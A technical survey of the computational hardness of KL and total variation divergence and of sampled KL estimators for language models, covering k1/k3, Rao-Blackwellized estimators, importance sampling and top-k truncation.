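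Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) prove in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* that no algorithm can decide whether two recurrent neural networks give every string the same probability. These networks, the standard architecture for language models before transformers, update a fixed number of hidden values after each token. The proof uses networks with ReLU units and rational weights of unlimited precision. A single hidden value can then store a whole string as the digits of one number, and a network can use its hidden values as memory for running any computer program.

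A pair in the style of their constructions shows what this means for KL. Both models write only the letter "a", and p stops with probability 1/2 at every step. The network q does the same while running some program in its hidden values. If the program halts at step T, q stops with probability 0.731 at that step, and afterwards returns to 1/2. The model p reaches step T with probability 1/2^T, so

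$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\frac{0.120}{2^T}$$

if the program halts, and zero if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which of these will happen for every program.

An algorithm that computed the KL in a form that lets us check whether it is zero would decide whether the program halts, and so would any approximation with a guaranteed relative error. The same applies to total variation distance and to every other divergence that is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Additive approximation is still possible for this pair. Running the program for seven steps is enough to find the KL to within 0.001 nats, because halting later would contribute less than that.

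Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide whether a network's probabilities for finite strings add up to one, which the definition of KL assumes. In one of their examples, the chance of stopping shrinks so fast as a string grows that finite strings receive less than 15% of the probability.

Both undecidability results depend on unlimited length and unlimited precision. Real language models have a maximum length and store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a computer with enough time could evaluate their KL divergence to any precision. The obstacle for these models is that the sum, though finite, has exponentially many terms, as in the formula example.

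### Models that only produce samples

An outsider can compute the probability of any string under all the models above. A GAN generator reports no probabilities, and that makes even additive error hard to control. Let q draw n hidden random bits, check whether they satisfy F, and output only the result, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let p always output 1. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-\ln\frac{\text{number of solutions of }F}{2^n}.$$

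The KL is 69.3 nats if F has one solution among 2^100 settings and infinite if it has none. An estimate within 0.1 nats would give the number of solutions to within about 10%, so such an additive approximation is NP-hard. The total variation distance between the same two models is 1 minus the fraction of settings that satisfy F, and 10,000 samples from q estimate it with a standard error of at most 0.005.

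With longer outputs, total variation is hard to approximate too. The standard version of this problem, Statistical Difference, takes as input two programs that turn random bits into outputs. The total variation distance between their output distributions is guaranteed to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, and the task is to decide which. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trace the study of such questions to Sahai and Vadhan, who proved this problem complete for statistical zero knowledge (SZK).

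SZK contains the yes-or-no questions for which a powerful prover can convince a sceptical verifier of the answer while revealing essentially nothing else. A guessing game connects it to total variation distance. The verifier secretly picks one of the two programs, runs it, and sends the output to the prover, who must guess which program produced it. The best possible guesser is right 83% of the time if the distance is 2/3 and 67% of the time if it is 1/3, so repeating the game distinguishes the two cases. The verifier learns nothing from a correct answer because it already knows which program it picked.

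Entropy Difference, another complete problem for SZK, is the task of deciding which of two programs has the higher output entropy, given that the entropies differ by at least 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. If both programs output m bits and u is the uniform distribution over m-bit strings, the KL from each program's output distribution to u is m ln 2 minus its entropy in nats. Estimating both KLs to within 0.34 nats would therefore identify the program with the higher entropy. An efficient algorithm with that accuracy for all such programs would solve every problem in SZK.

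Cryptographers rely on some problems in SZK being hard, although few researchers expect the class to contain NP-complete problems. Both complete problems give the full code of the programs as input, so having a generator's weights does not remove this kind of hardness. The difficulty is that many random inputs can produce the same output, and the output's probability depends on how many do.

### Total variation distance

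KL can be easier to compute exactly than total variation. When p and q are distributions over sequences of independent coin flips, KL is easy because it is the average under p of a sum of log-ratios, one per coin, and each coin's average can be computed separately. Exact total variation is #P-complete because it also depends on which sequences have a positive sum, meaning that p gives them a higher probability than q does. With a hundred coins of different biases, computing it resembles counting how many subsets of a list of numbers have a total above some limit.

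For approximation, total variation has an advantage. It equals the average under p of

$$\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big),$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. If both models report probabilities, 10,000 samples therefore give an estimate with a standard error of at most 0.005, even if some log-ratios are enormous.

Approximating total variation distance to within a relative error is harder, and the difficulty depends on the family of distributions. *Deterministic Approximation of the Total Variation Distance Between Spin Systems* (Li and Yang, 2026) reviews the progress. Deterministic polynomial-time methods now cover all pairs of product distributions. A randomised method covers mixtures of a fixed number of product distributions, the same family for which exact KL is #P-hard with only two components.

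Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even to decide whether the total variation distance between two Bayesian networks is zero. KL divergence is zero exactly when total variation distance is zero, so deciding whether KL is zero is also NP-hard, as is approximating it to any relative error.

### Ising models

Ising models are an intermediate case, where recent work shows fairly precisely what makes approximation possible. They come from the physics of magnets. Each of n spins is −1 or +1, and the probability of a configuration σ is

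$$\mu(\sigma)=\frac{w_\mu(\sigma)}{Z_\mu},\qquad w_\mu(\sigma)=\exp\!\big(\tfrac12\sigma^TJ\sigma+h^T\sigma\big).$$

The matrix J sets how strongly neighbouring spins prefer to agree or disagree, and h sets the bias of each spin. The normalising constant Z, called the partition function, is a sum over all 2^n configurations. The weight w is easy to compute but Z is #P-hard to compute exactly, so an outsider can compare two configurations under one model without knowing the probability of either. KL splits accordingly:

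$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbf{E}_\nu\!\Big[\ln\frac{w_\nu}{w_\mu}\Big]+\ln Z_\mu-\ln Z_\nu.$$

*On approximating the f-divergence between two Ising models* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves that a randomised algorithm can approximate this KL to any relative error ε, in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, if two conditions hold. First, both models must allow efficient sampling and efficient approximation of Z. Second, the probability of either value of any spin, given any values of other spins, must be at least some positive constant b.

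The algorithm first compares the two models' parameters. If they differ by more than about 1/n (for sparse networks of spins), the KL is at least 1 divided by some polynomial in n. No log-ratio can exceed n ln(1/b), which is 230 nats for 100 spins and b = 0.1. The algorithm then averages sampled log-ratios, taking enough samples to make the additive error small compared with the lower bound on the KL.

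If the parameters are closer than that, the KL may be so small that errors in the two partition functions would be much larger than it. The algorithm therefore avoids estimating either partition function. It draws configurations from μ and computes W = w_ν/w_μ for each. The true average of W is Z_ν/Z_μ, so dividing each W by the sample average gives an approximate probability ratio r = ν/μ. The average of r ln r − r + 1 then estimates the KL. As the models approach each other, the ratios all approach 1, and the estimate's error shrinks along with the KL.

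The method relies on a guarantee that Feng, Liu and Yang (2025) proved in *Approximating the total variation distance between spin systems*. Under the condition on b, the total variation distance between two Ising models is at least b²/2 times the difference in their parameters, measured on a suitable scale. So no parameter can matter only in rare configurations that samples would miss. The formula example has no such guarantee, because its p and q can have quite different weights but behave differently after only one prefix in 2^100.

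Feng and Fu also prove a hardness result for the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average, under μ, of the squared difference between ν/μ and 1. Squaring the ratio introduces the partition function of a third model, with interactions 2J_ν − J_μ, which can be intractable even when ν and μ are tractable. Suppose every spin has three neighbours, and each pair of neighbours that agree multiplies the weight of a configuration by 1/3 under ν and by 2/3 under μ. Both models allow efficient sampling and counting, but the third has a factor of 1/6, which is below the threshold of 1/3 where approximating Z becomes hard. No efficient algorithm can approximate the chi-squared divergence for all such pairs unless NP equals RP, the class of questions that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can answer with errors only on "yes" cases. The KL for the same pairs remains approximable because it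 involves only the two original partition functions.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove that, without these conditions, no efficient randomised algorithm can approximate the total variation distance between arbitrary Ising models to any chosen relative error, unless RP contains all of NP. They show that such an algorithm could be used to estimate the probability that a given spin is +1. Fixing one spin at a time and multiplying these probabilities would then make it possible to estimate the partition function, which is already known to be hard to approximate for arbitrary Ising models.

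Neither paper states a corresponding theorem for KL, but one follows from the same argument. Let ν be a copy of μ with a very strong bias that forces spin k to be +1. Given spin k, the two models have the same distribution over the other spins, so KL(ν||μ) is almost exactly −ln μ(spin k is +1). This formula has the same form as the one for the sampler that always outputs 1. An accurate KL would therefore give an accurate value of μ(spin k is +1), and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

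Comparing two distributions on only part of each configuration can be much harder than comparing them on the whole. Feng and colleagues consider random sets of non-adjacent vertices in a network, in a parameter range where sampling and approximate counting are both easy. The total variation distance between two such models is easy to approximate. The distance for a single vertex is the difference between its probabilities of being in the set under the two models, yet approximating it even to within a polynomial factor is #P-hard. Approximating it to within an additive error remains easy. The hard cases involve two probabilities that are almost equal. KL probably has the same problem, because for two close probabilities it behaves like the square of their difference. Comparing language models on only their final answers, without the reasoning text before them, is a partial comparison of this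 kind.

The algorithms for Ising models described so far are randomised. Li and Yang have since found deterministic algorithms for total variation in networks where each spin has a limited number of neighbours and the parameters stay within certain ranges, but their theorems do not cover KL.

### A particular pair of trained models

These are all worst-case results about infinite families of inputs. Two specific language models, with a fixed prompt and a maximum length, form a single input, so no theorem of this kind can show that their KL divergence is infeasible to compute.

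The KL between some pairs of models is easy to compute exactly, even when the networks are complicated. Suppose a developer changes only the probabilities of a language model's first token, for instance to make it open with "Yes" more often. The original and changed models assign the same probabilities to whatever follows a given first token, so all later terms in the chain rule are zero. The KL is then a sum of 50,000 terms, one for each possible first token.

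The hardness of relative-error approximation also matters less when the divergence is known to be large, because a small additive error is then also a small relative error. The hard cases in the formula example have divergences near zero, or log-ratios so large that a very rare event dominates the average. Fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour across many common prefixes, and such changes are easy to detect by sampling.

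But training gives no guarantee like the one for Ising models. The network that evaluates F is small and ordinary, and a developer could build the same behaviour into a language model, making it differ from its reference model only after a rare kind of prompt. Whether a given pair is like this depends on the two models and can't be determined from worst-case theory.

These theorems also don't show that exact KL is hard to compute for typical pairs of trained models. Showing that would require an average-case result over the kinds of weights that training produces, which none of the proofs above attempts. Nobody reports an exact KL between two large language models simply because the sum over prefixes has too many terms to compute and nobody has found a faster method.

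## How accurate are sampled estimates when both models report probabilities?

A few hundred sampled outputs can be enough to estimate the KL divergence between a fine-tuned language model and its reference model to within a few per cent, but accuracy depends heavily on the estimator. One popular formula becomes very noisy once the divergence exceeds about one nat, and reusing outputs from a different model can multiply the number of samples needed by millions.

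### The plain estimate, k1

The plain estimate of KL(p||q) is the average of k1, the log-ratio L = log(p(x)/q(x)), over M outputs drawn from p. It is unbiased for any M.

The estimate can still be negative, because the log-ratio L is negative for every output that has a higher probability under q than under p, and a small sample can contain too many of these. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), which swaps the labels p and q, tests two nearly identical Gaussians. Both have standard deviation 1 and their means are 0.1 apart, so the true KL is 0.005 nats. L has a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times the true KL, and 48% of single samples give a negative estimate. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true KL takes 40,000 samples. If the means are 1 apart, the KL is 0.5 nats and 400 samples are enough.

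For Gaussians that differ only in their means, the variance of L is exactly twice the KL, and this is roughly true of any two distributions that are close. The standard deviation therefore shrinks more slowly than the KL, and estimates of small divergences have the largest relative error.

### k2 and k3

Schulman's other two estimators are never negative. k2 is L²/2. k3 adds a correction to the log-ratio:

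$$k_3=L+\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1=e^{-L}-1+L.$$

The average of q(x)/p(x) under p is the sum of q(x) over all outputs, which is 1. The correction therefore averages zero, and k3 is unbiased. The estimate is also never negative, because the curve e^(−L) never falls below its tangent line 1 − L. The correction is what statisticians call a control variate. It tends to be high when L is low, so the two partly offset each other.

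Expanding the exponential gives k3 = L²/2 − L³/6 + L⁴/24 − …, and k2 is the first term of this series. When every log-ratio is small, the remaining terms hardly matter and k2 is nearly unbiased. For the coins from the first section, where p lands heads 90% of the time and q 60%, they do matter:

| Estimator | Heads | Tails | Average under p | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.405 | −1.386 | 0.226 | 0.538 |
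| k2 | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.170 | 0.264 |
| k3 | 0.072 | 1.614 | 0.226 | 0.462 |

k2 can be biased in either direction. It is 25% too low here and 25% too high in Schulman's test, where the means are 1 apart. For Gaussians that differ only in their means, k2 averages KL + KL²/2, so when the KL is 6.76 nats, that average is 29.6 nats.

In Schulman's test with a KL of 0.005, k2 and k3 both had a standard deviation of 1.42 times the true value, which reduces the number of samples needed from 40,000 to about 200. At 0.5 nats, k3 still had a slightly smaller standard deviation than k1 (1.7 times the true value, against 2). Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2.

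Both tests used small divergences. For Gaussians with shifted means, the variance of k3 is e^(2KL) − 1 − 2KL, while that of k1 is 2KL. The two variances are equal at a KL of about 0.63 nats, and above that k3 is noisier. At 2 nats, k3 has a standard deviation of 7.0, against 2.0 for k1. The variance of k3 can be infinite when the KL is small. If p and q are Gaussians with equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the KL is 0.318 nats and k1 has a standard deviation of 0.53. But q(x)/p(x) grows so fast in the tails that its variance under p is infinite, and so is the variance of k3.

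k3 also needs p to be able to produce everything that q can. Suppose p samples only from its most probable tokens, and that these tokens have 99% of q's probability at each step. After 100 tokens, p could have written only 37% of q's outputs by probability. The ratio q/p then averages 0.37 instead of 1, so k3 is 0.63 nats too low on average. k1 has no such bias.

When the models are almost identical, rounding becomes a problem. For L = 0.001, k3 should be 0.0000005. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, e^(−0.001) rounds to 1, so the formula returns 0.001, which is 2,000 times too large. Computing in higher precision, with a library function for e^x − 1, avoids this error.

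The accuracy of these estimators doesn't determine how they behave when training code differentiates them. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) points out, for example, that the gradient of k1 averages zero when the samples come from the model being trained.

### Averaging exactly over the next token

For autoregressive models, the chain rule provides another estimator. Total KL is the average, over sequences drawn from p, of the next-token divergences along each sequence. We can therefore sample a sequence x from p and compute

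$$\hat D(x)=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\,|\,x_{<t})\big),$$

where each term is an exact sum over the vocabulary. This is the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which Amini and colleagues proposed for language models. It is unbiased by the chain rule, and it can't be negative because none of its terms can.

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator varies less than k1 in the two-flip example from the first section. In that example, p and q use their respective coins for the first flip. If it is heads, they agree on the second flip. If it is tails, p assigns heads a 50% chance on the second flip and q assigns it 1%. The true KL is 0.388. k1 returns 0.405 if the first flip is heads, and either 2.526 or −2.069 if it is tails, depending on the second flip. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator returns 0.226 after heads and 1.841 after tails, regardless of the second flip. Its standard deviation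 is 0.48, compared with 0.73 for k1.

The extra computation is minor because a language model already calculates its whole next-token distribution at every step. Memory can be a bigger problem. With the Qwen vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, the probabilities for one 1,000-token output take up 0.6 gigabytes per model in 32-bit numbers.

Amini and colleagues also stated a theorem that this estimator's variance is never larger than k1's. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), including two of the three original authors, showed in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* that the theorem is false. In their counterexample, p generates "ax" or "bx" with probability 1/2 each, while q generates "ax" or "bx" with probability 1/4 each and "bz" with probability 1/2.

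Both of p's outputs have log-ratio ln 2 = 0.693, so k1 gives the correct divergence for either one. The first letter contributes 0.144 to the Rao-Blackwellized estimate. After "a", the models assign the same probabilities to the second letter, so the total stays at 0.144. After "b", the second letter adds ln 3 = 1.099, for a total of 1.242. Both totals are wrong, although they average to the correct value of 0.693.

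k1 equals the Rao-Blackwellized estimate plus the noise from sampling a token from p at each step. Removing this noise normally reduces the variance, but in the counterexample, drawing "b" lowers the first letter's log-ratio by exactly as much as it raises the later divergence. Averaging over the first letter removes this cancellation, so the variance rises.

Re and colleagues prove that a mixture of the two estimators, with the best fixed weight, never has a higher variance than k1. In practice the weight has to be fitted from data, and fitting it on the same samples as the estimate introduces a bias. They therefore fit it on one part of the data and apply it to another.

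### A measurement on GPT-2

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews. They used this model as the reference q and fine-tuned a copy, p, to write positive reviews. The fine-tuning used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. They took 512 prompts of 2 to 8 tokens from real reviews and sampled 4,000 outputs per prompt from p. Re and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a model they trained the same way.

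| Estimator | Original: mean and spread | Rerun: mean and spread |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.69 ± 3.32 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.47 ± 35.67 |
| k3 with a fitted weight on the correction | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.36 ± 11.44 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.69 ± 2.05 |
| Fitted mixture of k1 and Rao-Blackwellized | not tested | 6.69 ± 1.90 |

All figures are in nats, for one output per prompt. The spreads in the two columns differ by a factor of about 20 because they appear to measure different things. The rerun gives the standard deviation for a single output, while the original seems to give it for an average of 512 outputs, one per prompt. Dividing the rerun's 3.32 by √512 gives 0.15, close to the original 0.16. With a standard deviation of 3.32, a single output gives a poor estimate of a KL of 6.7 nats. Both spreads reflect only the randomness of the outputs, so using these prompts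 to represent all film reviews would add further error.

k3 does badly because some outputs are far more likely under the reference model. Fine-tuning made negative reviews rare, but p still writes one occasionally, and for these q(x)/p(x) can be enormous. Amini and colleagues found the problem worst for neutral and negative prompts. Adjusting the weight on the correction gave no improvement over k1 in the original and made things worse than k1 in the rerun. The best weight depends on the variance of q/p, which is itself hard to estimate because the same rare outputs dominate it.

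The Rao-Blackwellized estimator reduced the variance by about half in the original and by 62% in the rerun, equivalent to taking two to three times as many samples. The gain depends on the pair of models. On outputs of up to 256 tokens, Re and colleagues found that the estimator's variance was 0.86 times k1's for the GPT-2 pair, 0.77 times for the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu-3 and its reference, and 0.32 times for Google's Gemma-2 after three rounds of fine-tuning. When they compared Gemma-2 models from consecutive rounds, the ratio was 0.06 to 0.11, equivalent to taking 9 to 17 times as many samples.

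Averaging over single tokens helps most when the models are close, because token-by-token noise then makes up nearly all of k1's variance. The standard deviation of this noise falls only with the square root of the divergence. When the models are further apart, more of the variance comes from differences between whole outputs, which this averaging does not remove.

k1 had the lower variance on 1.5% of the 4,096 prompts overall, and on 12.3% of those for Tülu-3. The excess was usually small. On the prompts where the Rao-Blackwellized estimator did worse, its variance was typically 13% higher than k1's, and the fitted mixture brought it to 3% lower.

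### Looking further ahead than one token

Re and colleagues treat the Rao-Blackwellized estimator as one case of a general method for estimating the average of any function f of a model's output. The method uses a "potential" φ, which assigns each prefix a guess at the final value of f. For a sampled output x, the guess at the end is replaced by f(x), so f(x) equals the guess for the empty prefix plus the sum of the changes in the guess after each token. The method replaces each change with its average over the possible next tokens.

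The estimate is unbiased for any reasonable φ, but its variance depends on how good the guesses are. If φ is the log-ratio of the prefix so far, the result is the Rao-Blackwellized estimator of KL. If φ were the true expected value of f given the prefix, every average change would be zero and a single sample would give the exact answer, but computing that φ is usually as hard as the original problem.

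For KL, the log-ratio of the prefix does not account for what is likely to come later. A φ that also predicted future divergence could do better, but Re and colleagues did not try one for KL. They did train predictors of this kind for the probability that a text reaches a given level of reading difficulty, and reduced the variance by a median of 12% compared with an existing method.

The gains were much larger for estimating how often GPT-2 writes particular phrases. For this task, φ included the probability that the model would complete a phrase from each possible starting point. For half of the 3,700 phrases with usable comparisons, the method needed at most 1.3% of the computation that ordinary sampling needed for the same variance. Phrases of seven or more tokens never appeared in 4 million ordinary samples, but the method produced an estimate for each one.

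### How many samples guarantee a given accuracy?

If every log-ratio lies between −B and B, Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of N samples can be wrong by t or more:

$$P(\text{error}\ge t)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{Nt^2}{2B^2}\Big).$$

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for N gives

$$N=\frac{2B^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t^2}.$$

In the formula example from the previous section, the log-ratios never exceed ln 3 in absolute value, so B = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. Getting the error below 0.01 nats with 95% confidence takes about 89,000 samples, regardless of how many variables the formula has.

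For language models, B grows with the length of the output. Suppose the two models' probabilities for a token never differ by more than a factor of 148, a log-ratio of 5 nats. For 1,000-token outputs, B is then 5,000, and an error below 0.1 nats with 95% confidence takes about 18 billion samples. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate lies between 0 and B, half the range, so it needs a quarter as many samples, about 4.6 billion.

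Real estimates usually need far fewer outputs than Hoeffding's inequality requires. With the standard deviation of 3.32 nats that Re and colleagues measured, the normal approximation gives an error below 0.1 nats with 95% confidence after about 4,200 outputs. Part of the gap arises because their outputs were shorter than 1,000 tokens, but the main reason is that Hoeffding's inequality allows for log-ratios of +5,000 and −5,000 in equal numbers, which no pair of models can produce. Because q/p averages at most 1 under p, the chance of a log-ratio below −a is at most e^(−a). For example, a log-ratio below −10 occurs at most once in 22,000 samples on average.

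Large positive log-ratios have no such limit. If one output in 10,000 has a log-ratio of 5,000, it adds 0.5 nats to the KL, but about 90% of the time a set of 1,000 samples won't include it. The measured spread will then be too small as well, so the normal approximation won't reveal the error.

Bernstein's inequality uses both the range and the true variance to give a guarantee between these extremes. For the 1,000-token case, about 1.1 million samples are enough if the true standard deviation is at most 33.2 nats (ten times the GPT-2 figure). However, that limit has to be known independently of the samples, which may have missed the rare outputs.

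### Reusing samples from another model

Generating text takes a lot of compute, so training code often reuses outputs from an earlier version of the model. If the outputs come from a model μ instead of p, weighting each one by p(x)/μ(x) corrects for the difference in how often the two models produce it. The average of the weight times the log-ratio log(p(x)/q(x)) is then an unbiased estimate of KL(p||q). The accuracy of this method, called importance sampling, depends on how far p is from μ.

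In *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved that importance sampling requires roughly exp(KL(p||μ)) samples from μ, provided the logarithm of the weight does not vary much between outputs of p. An output typical of p has a weight of about exp(KL), so it is about that many times rarer under μ. A much smaller sample from μ will probably contain no such outputs.

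At 6.76 nats, the divergence in the GPT-2 experiment, the threshold is about 860 samples. At 20 nats it is about 5 × 10^8. Two versions of a model that differ by 0.02 nats per token reach 20 nats over 1,000 tokens. Reusing outputs from the previous training step requires almost no extra samples if the whole-output divergence is 0.01 nats, but the number needed rises quickly as the model moves away from the version that produced them.

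The threshold is approximate. If s is the typical variation in the log-weight, the theorem gives the required number of samples to within a factor of about e^s in either direction. With s = 3.32, as in the rerun on GPT-2, the range is about 30 to 24,000 samples. Sampling directly from p has no such threshold, so the k1 estimate can be accurate with a few hundred samples even when the divergence is 20 nats, if the log-ratios don't vary much.

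The same theorem may explain why k3 was too low on GPT-2. The correction in k3 averages q/p over samples from p, which is importance sampling with q as the target, so it needs about exp(KL(q||p)) samples. With fewer, the average is usually well below 1. An estimate of 6.28 instead of 6.76 means the average was about 0.52. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability, but too few samples from the tail would also produce it, and k3 was too low in the rerun as well.

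Choosing the sample size from the variance of the weights can greatly overestimate how many samples are needed. For 100 flips of the coins from the first section, with the 60% coin as the source and the 90% coin as the target, the KL is 22.6 nats and the threshold is about 7 × 10^9 samples, but the variance formula gives 7 × 10^13. The variance measured from the samples can instead be too low, because the weights look similar until an important output turns up. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore warn against using the measured variance to decide when to stop sampling.

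*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) refines the threshold for estimates of rare-event probabilities. As the problem grows harder, the estimate converges in relative terms if and only if the weight of an output drawn from the target becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. This can happen with far fewer than exp(KL) samples, because a few outputs with enormous weights can raise the KL without affecting the typical weight.

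For example, suppose p and μ are nearly the same on 99% of p's outputs, but the log-weight on the other 1% is 2,000. KL(p||μ) is 20 nats, yet 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the probability of almost any event to within about 0.02. The same samples would be useless for estimating the KL, because nearly all of it comes from the 1% they miss.

The variance formula is not always so pessimistic. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) analysed two samplers for rare events in systems with small random noise. They found that the KL threshold and the variance gave the same growth rates as the noise shrank, though with different constants.

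A related limit applies when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, which is common when p is known only up to a constant. The natural estimate of KL(p||μ) from N rescaled weights is log N minus their entropy, so it can't exceed log N, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples, however different the models are. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) gives a lower ceiling for a procedure that draws N outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is its reward. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, the ceiling is log(N/(1 + (N−1)e^(−βR_max))). With N = 1,000 and βR_max = 5, that is 4.9 nats.

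### Keeping only the top k tokens

The Rao-Blackwellized estimator needs complete next-token distributions, but the software that generates text for training often returns only the k most probable tokens, and storing more is costly. Call these k tokens H and the rest of the vocabulary T. Grouping the tokens this way splits the next-token KL into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathrm{KL}_{\text{groups}}+p(H)\,\mathrm{KL}_H+p(T)\,\mathrm{KL}_T.$$

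KL_groups compares how much total probability the models give to H and to T. KL_H and KL_T compare the distributions within each group, rescaled to add up to 1.

One common shortcut rescales both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over H and reports KL_H alone, which can be above or below the true KL. When k = 1, KL_H is always zero because both models give the single remaining token a probability of 1. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) excludes k = 1 from its experiments for this reason. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes the rescaled version as a different training objective from full KL, not a more efficient way to compute it. Training on it with k = 256 cut peak memory on GPT-2 Small from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes but raised the final-layer KL from 0.043 to 0.054.

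A better shortcut treats T as a single token. This keeps KL_groups and the H term and drops only the last term. Because that term is never negative, the result is a lower bound on the next-token KL. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) uses this bound to train small models to imitate a larger one. Zhou, Yao and colleagues use it in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) to limit how far a model moves during reinforcement learning. They call the bound extremely tight because the top tokens typically hold more than 99% of the probability.

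But high coverage does not guarantee a small error, because the missing term also depends on KL_T. Suppose both models give the top tokens the same probabilities, 99% in total. p gives the remaining 1% to a single token, to which q gives a probability of only 10^−8. The next-token KL is 0.01 × ln(10^6) = 0.138 nats, but the lower bound is zero. If this happened at each of 100 positions, the estimate would be 13.8 nats too low.

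Results from distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities, are mixed. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) chose k = 16 because the 16 most probable tokens held most of the probability. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) lists values of k from 10 to 128 in recent work, along with conflicting findings about whether truncation does harm. Several studies found it harmless or even helpful. Another study found a loss of 0.11 nats at k = 128, and yet another found that truncation dropped tokens critical for using tools even though it kept 99.99% of the probability. These results concern how well the student learns, so they are only indirect evidence about errors in measuring KL.

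For measurement, the bias can be avoided if both models also report the probability of the token drawn from p. The estimate sums p log(p/q) exactly over p's top k tokens and, when the drawn token falls outside them, adds that token's log-ratio, log(p/q). On average, this added term equals the tail's contribution to the KL, so the estimate is unbiased for any k. The estimate can occasionally be negative, and a rare tail token with a huge log-ratio still makes it noisy. It also requires q's probabilities for p's top k tokens, which a service that returns only q's own top k may not provide.

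## What can be estimated from samples alone?

The estimators in the previous section need the probabilities that both models give to an output, but GANs, text-only services and real-world data don't provide them. With only N samples from q and no assumptions about the distributions, no method can guarantee that KL(p||q) is above ln N, however large the true value is. Many methods return larger estimates, which can be accurate only if the data are regular enough to suit the method.

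### Replacing probabilities with frequencies

The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, puts observed frequencies into the KL formula in place of the unknown probabilities. It works for two coins and a few hundred flips. With more outcomes, p's sample often contains something that q's sample lacks. The estimated q is then zero for that outcome, and the estimated KL is infinite. Even if we know p exactly, the estimate stays infinite until q's sample contains every outcome that p can produce. If q is uniform over 50,000 tokens and p can produce all of them, that takes about 570,000 samples on average. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2016) points out that the plug-in estimate has infinite bias, because an infinite result is always possible.

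Adding a small constant c to each of q's counts makes the estimate finite, but the result can depend heavily on c. Suppose p is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and 100 flips of an unknown coin q all land heads. The estimated KL(p||q) is 0.146 nats with c = 1 and 0.596 nats with c = 0.01, and the flips provide no basis for choosing between these values of c.

Bu and colleagues prove that no other formula solves this problem in general, even for two outcomes. Let p be a fair coin and q a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/100,000 or e^(−50,000). With either probability, 1,000 flips of q all land tails at least 99% of the time, and any estimator must then return the same number for both. But KL(p||q) is 5.06 nats for the first probability and about 25,000 for the second. For any sample size, we can choose a pair of even smaller probabilities, so the worst-case squared error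 is infinite.

The problem becomes solvable if p(x)/q(x) never exceeds some known limit f. For k outcomes, m samples from p and n from q, Bu and colleagues show that the smallest achievable worst-case mean squared error is, up to a constant factor and under some technical conditions,

$$\Big(\frac{k}{m\ln k}+\frac{kf}{n\ln k}\Big)^2+\frac{\ln^2 f}{m}+\frac{f}{n}.$$

The squared bracket comes from bias and the other two terms from variance. The limit f matters much more for n than for m, because the outcomes that contribute most to the KL can be f times rarer under q. With 50,000 tokens and f = 148 (a log-ratio of 5 nats), estimation requires many more than 4,600 samples from p and 680,000 from q. The plug-in estimator that adds a constant to the counts requires about 11 times as many of each. The better estimator replaces the logarithm with a polynomial for outcomes that appear only a few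 times, where the plug-in bias is worst.

These figures are for the next-token distribution at a single prefix, which someone could feasibly sample from a text-only service. For strings of 100 tokens, k is about 10^470, which is far too large for counting to work.

Continuous data can be easier, because nearby points usually have similar densities. A nearest-neighbour estimator measures the distance from each p sample to the closest other p sample and to the closest q sample. If the second distance is twice the first in d dimensions, and there are equally many samples from p and q, the estimated density ratio of p to q is 2^d. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) notes that such estimates converge to the true KL with unlimited data but are biased with finite data. On a set of binary images with a known KL, the estimates were reliable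 for 6 to 15 dimensions and increasingly too low above that.

### The ln N limit

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that even a lower bound on the true value can never be large if it is distribution-free and high-confidence. Such a bound is a procedure that takes a sample and returns a number that is no higher than the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution.

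Their result for entropy relies on the birthday paradox. Suppose a million sampled strings are all different. They could come from a uniform distribution over 10^470 strings, which has an entropy of 1,082 nats. But a pool of only 2 × 10^13 strings would also produce a million different ones about 97.5% of the time, and its entropy is at most 30.6 nats. A lower bound valid for the small pool therefore can't exceed 30.6 nats on most such samples.

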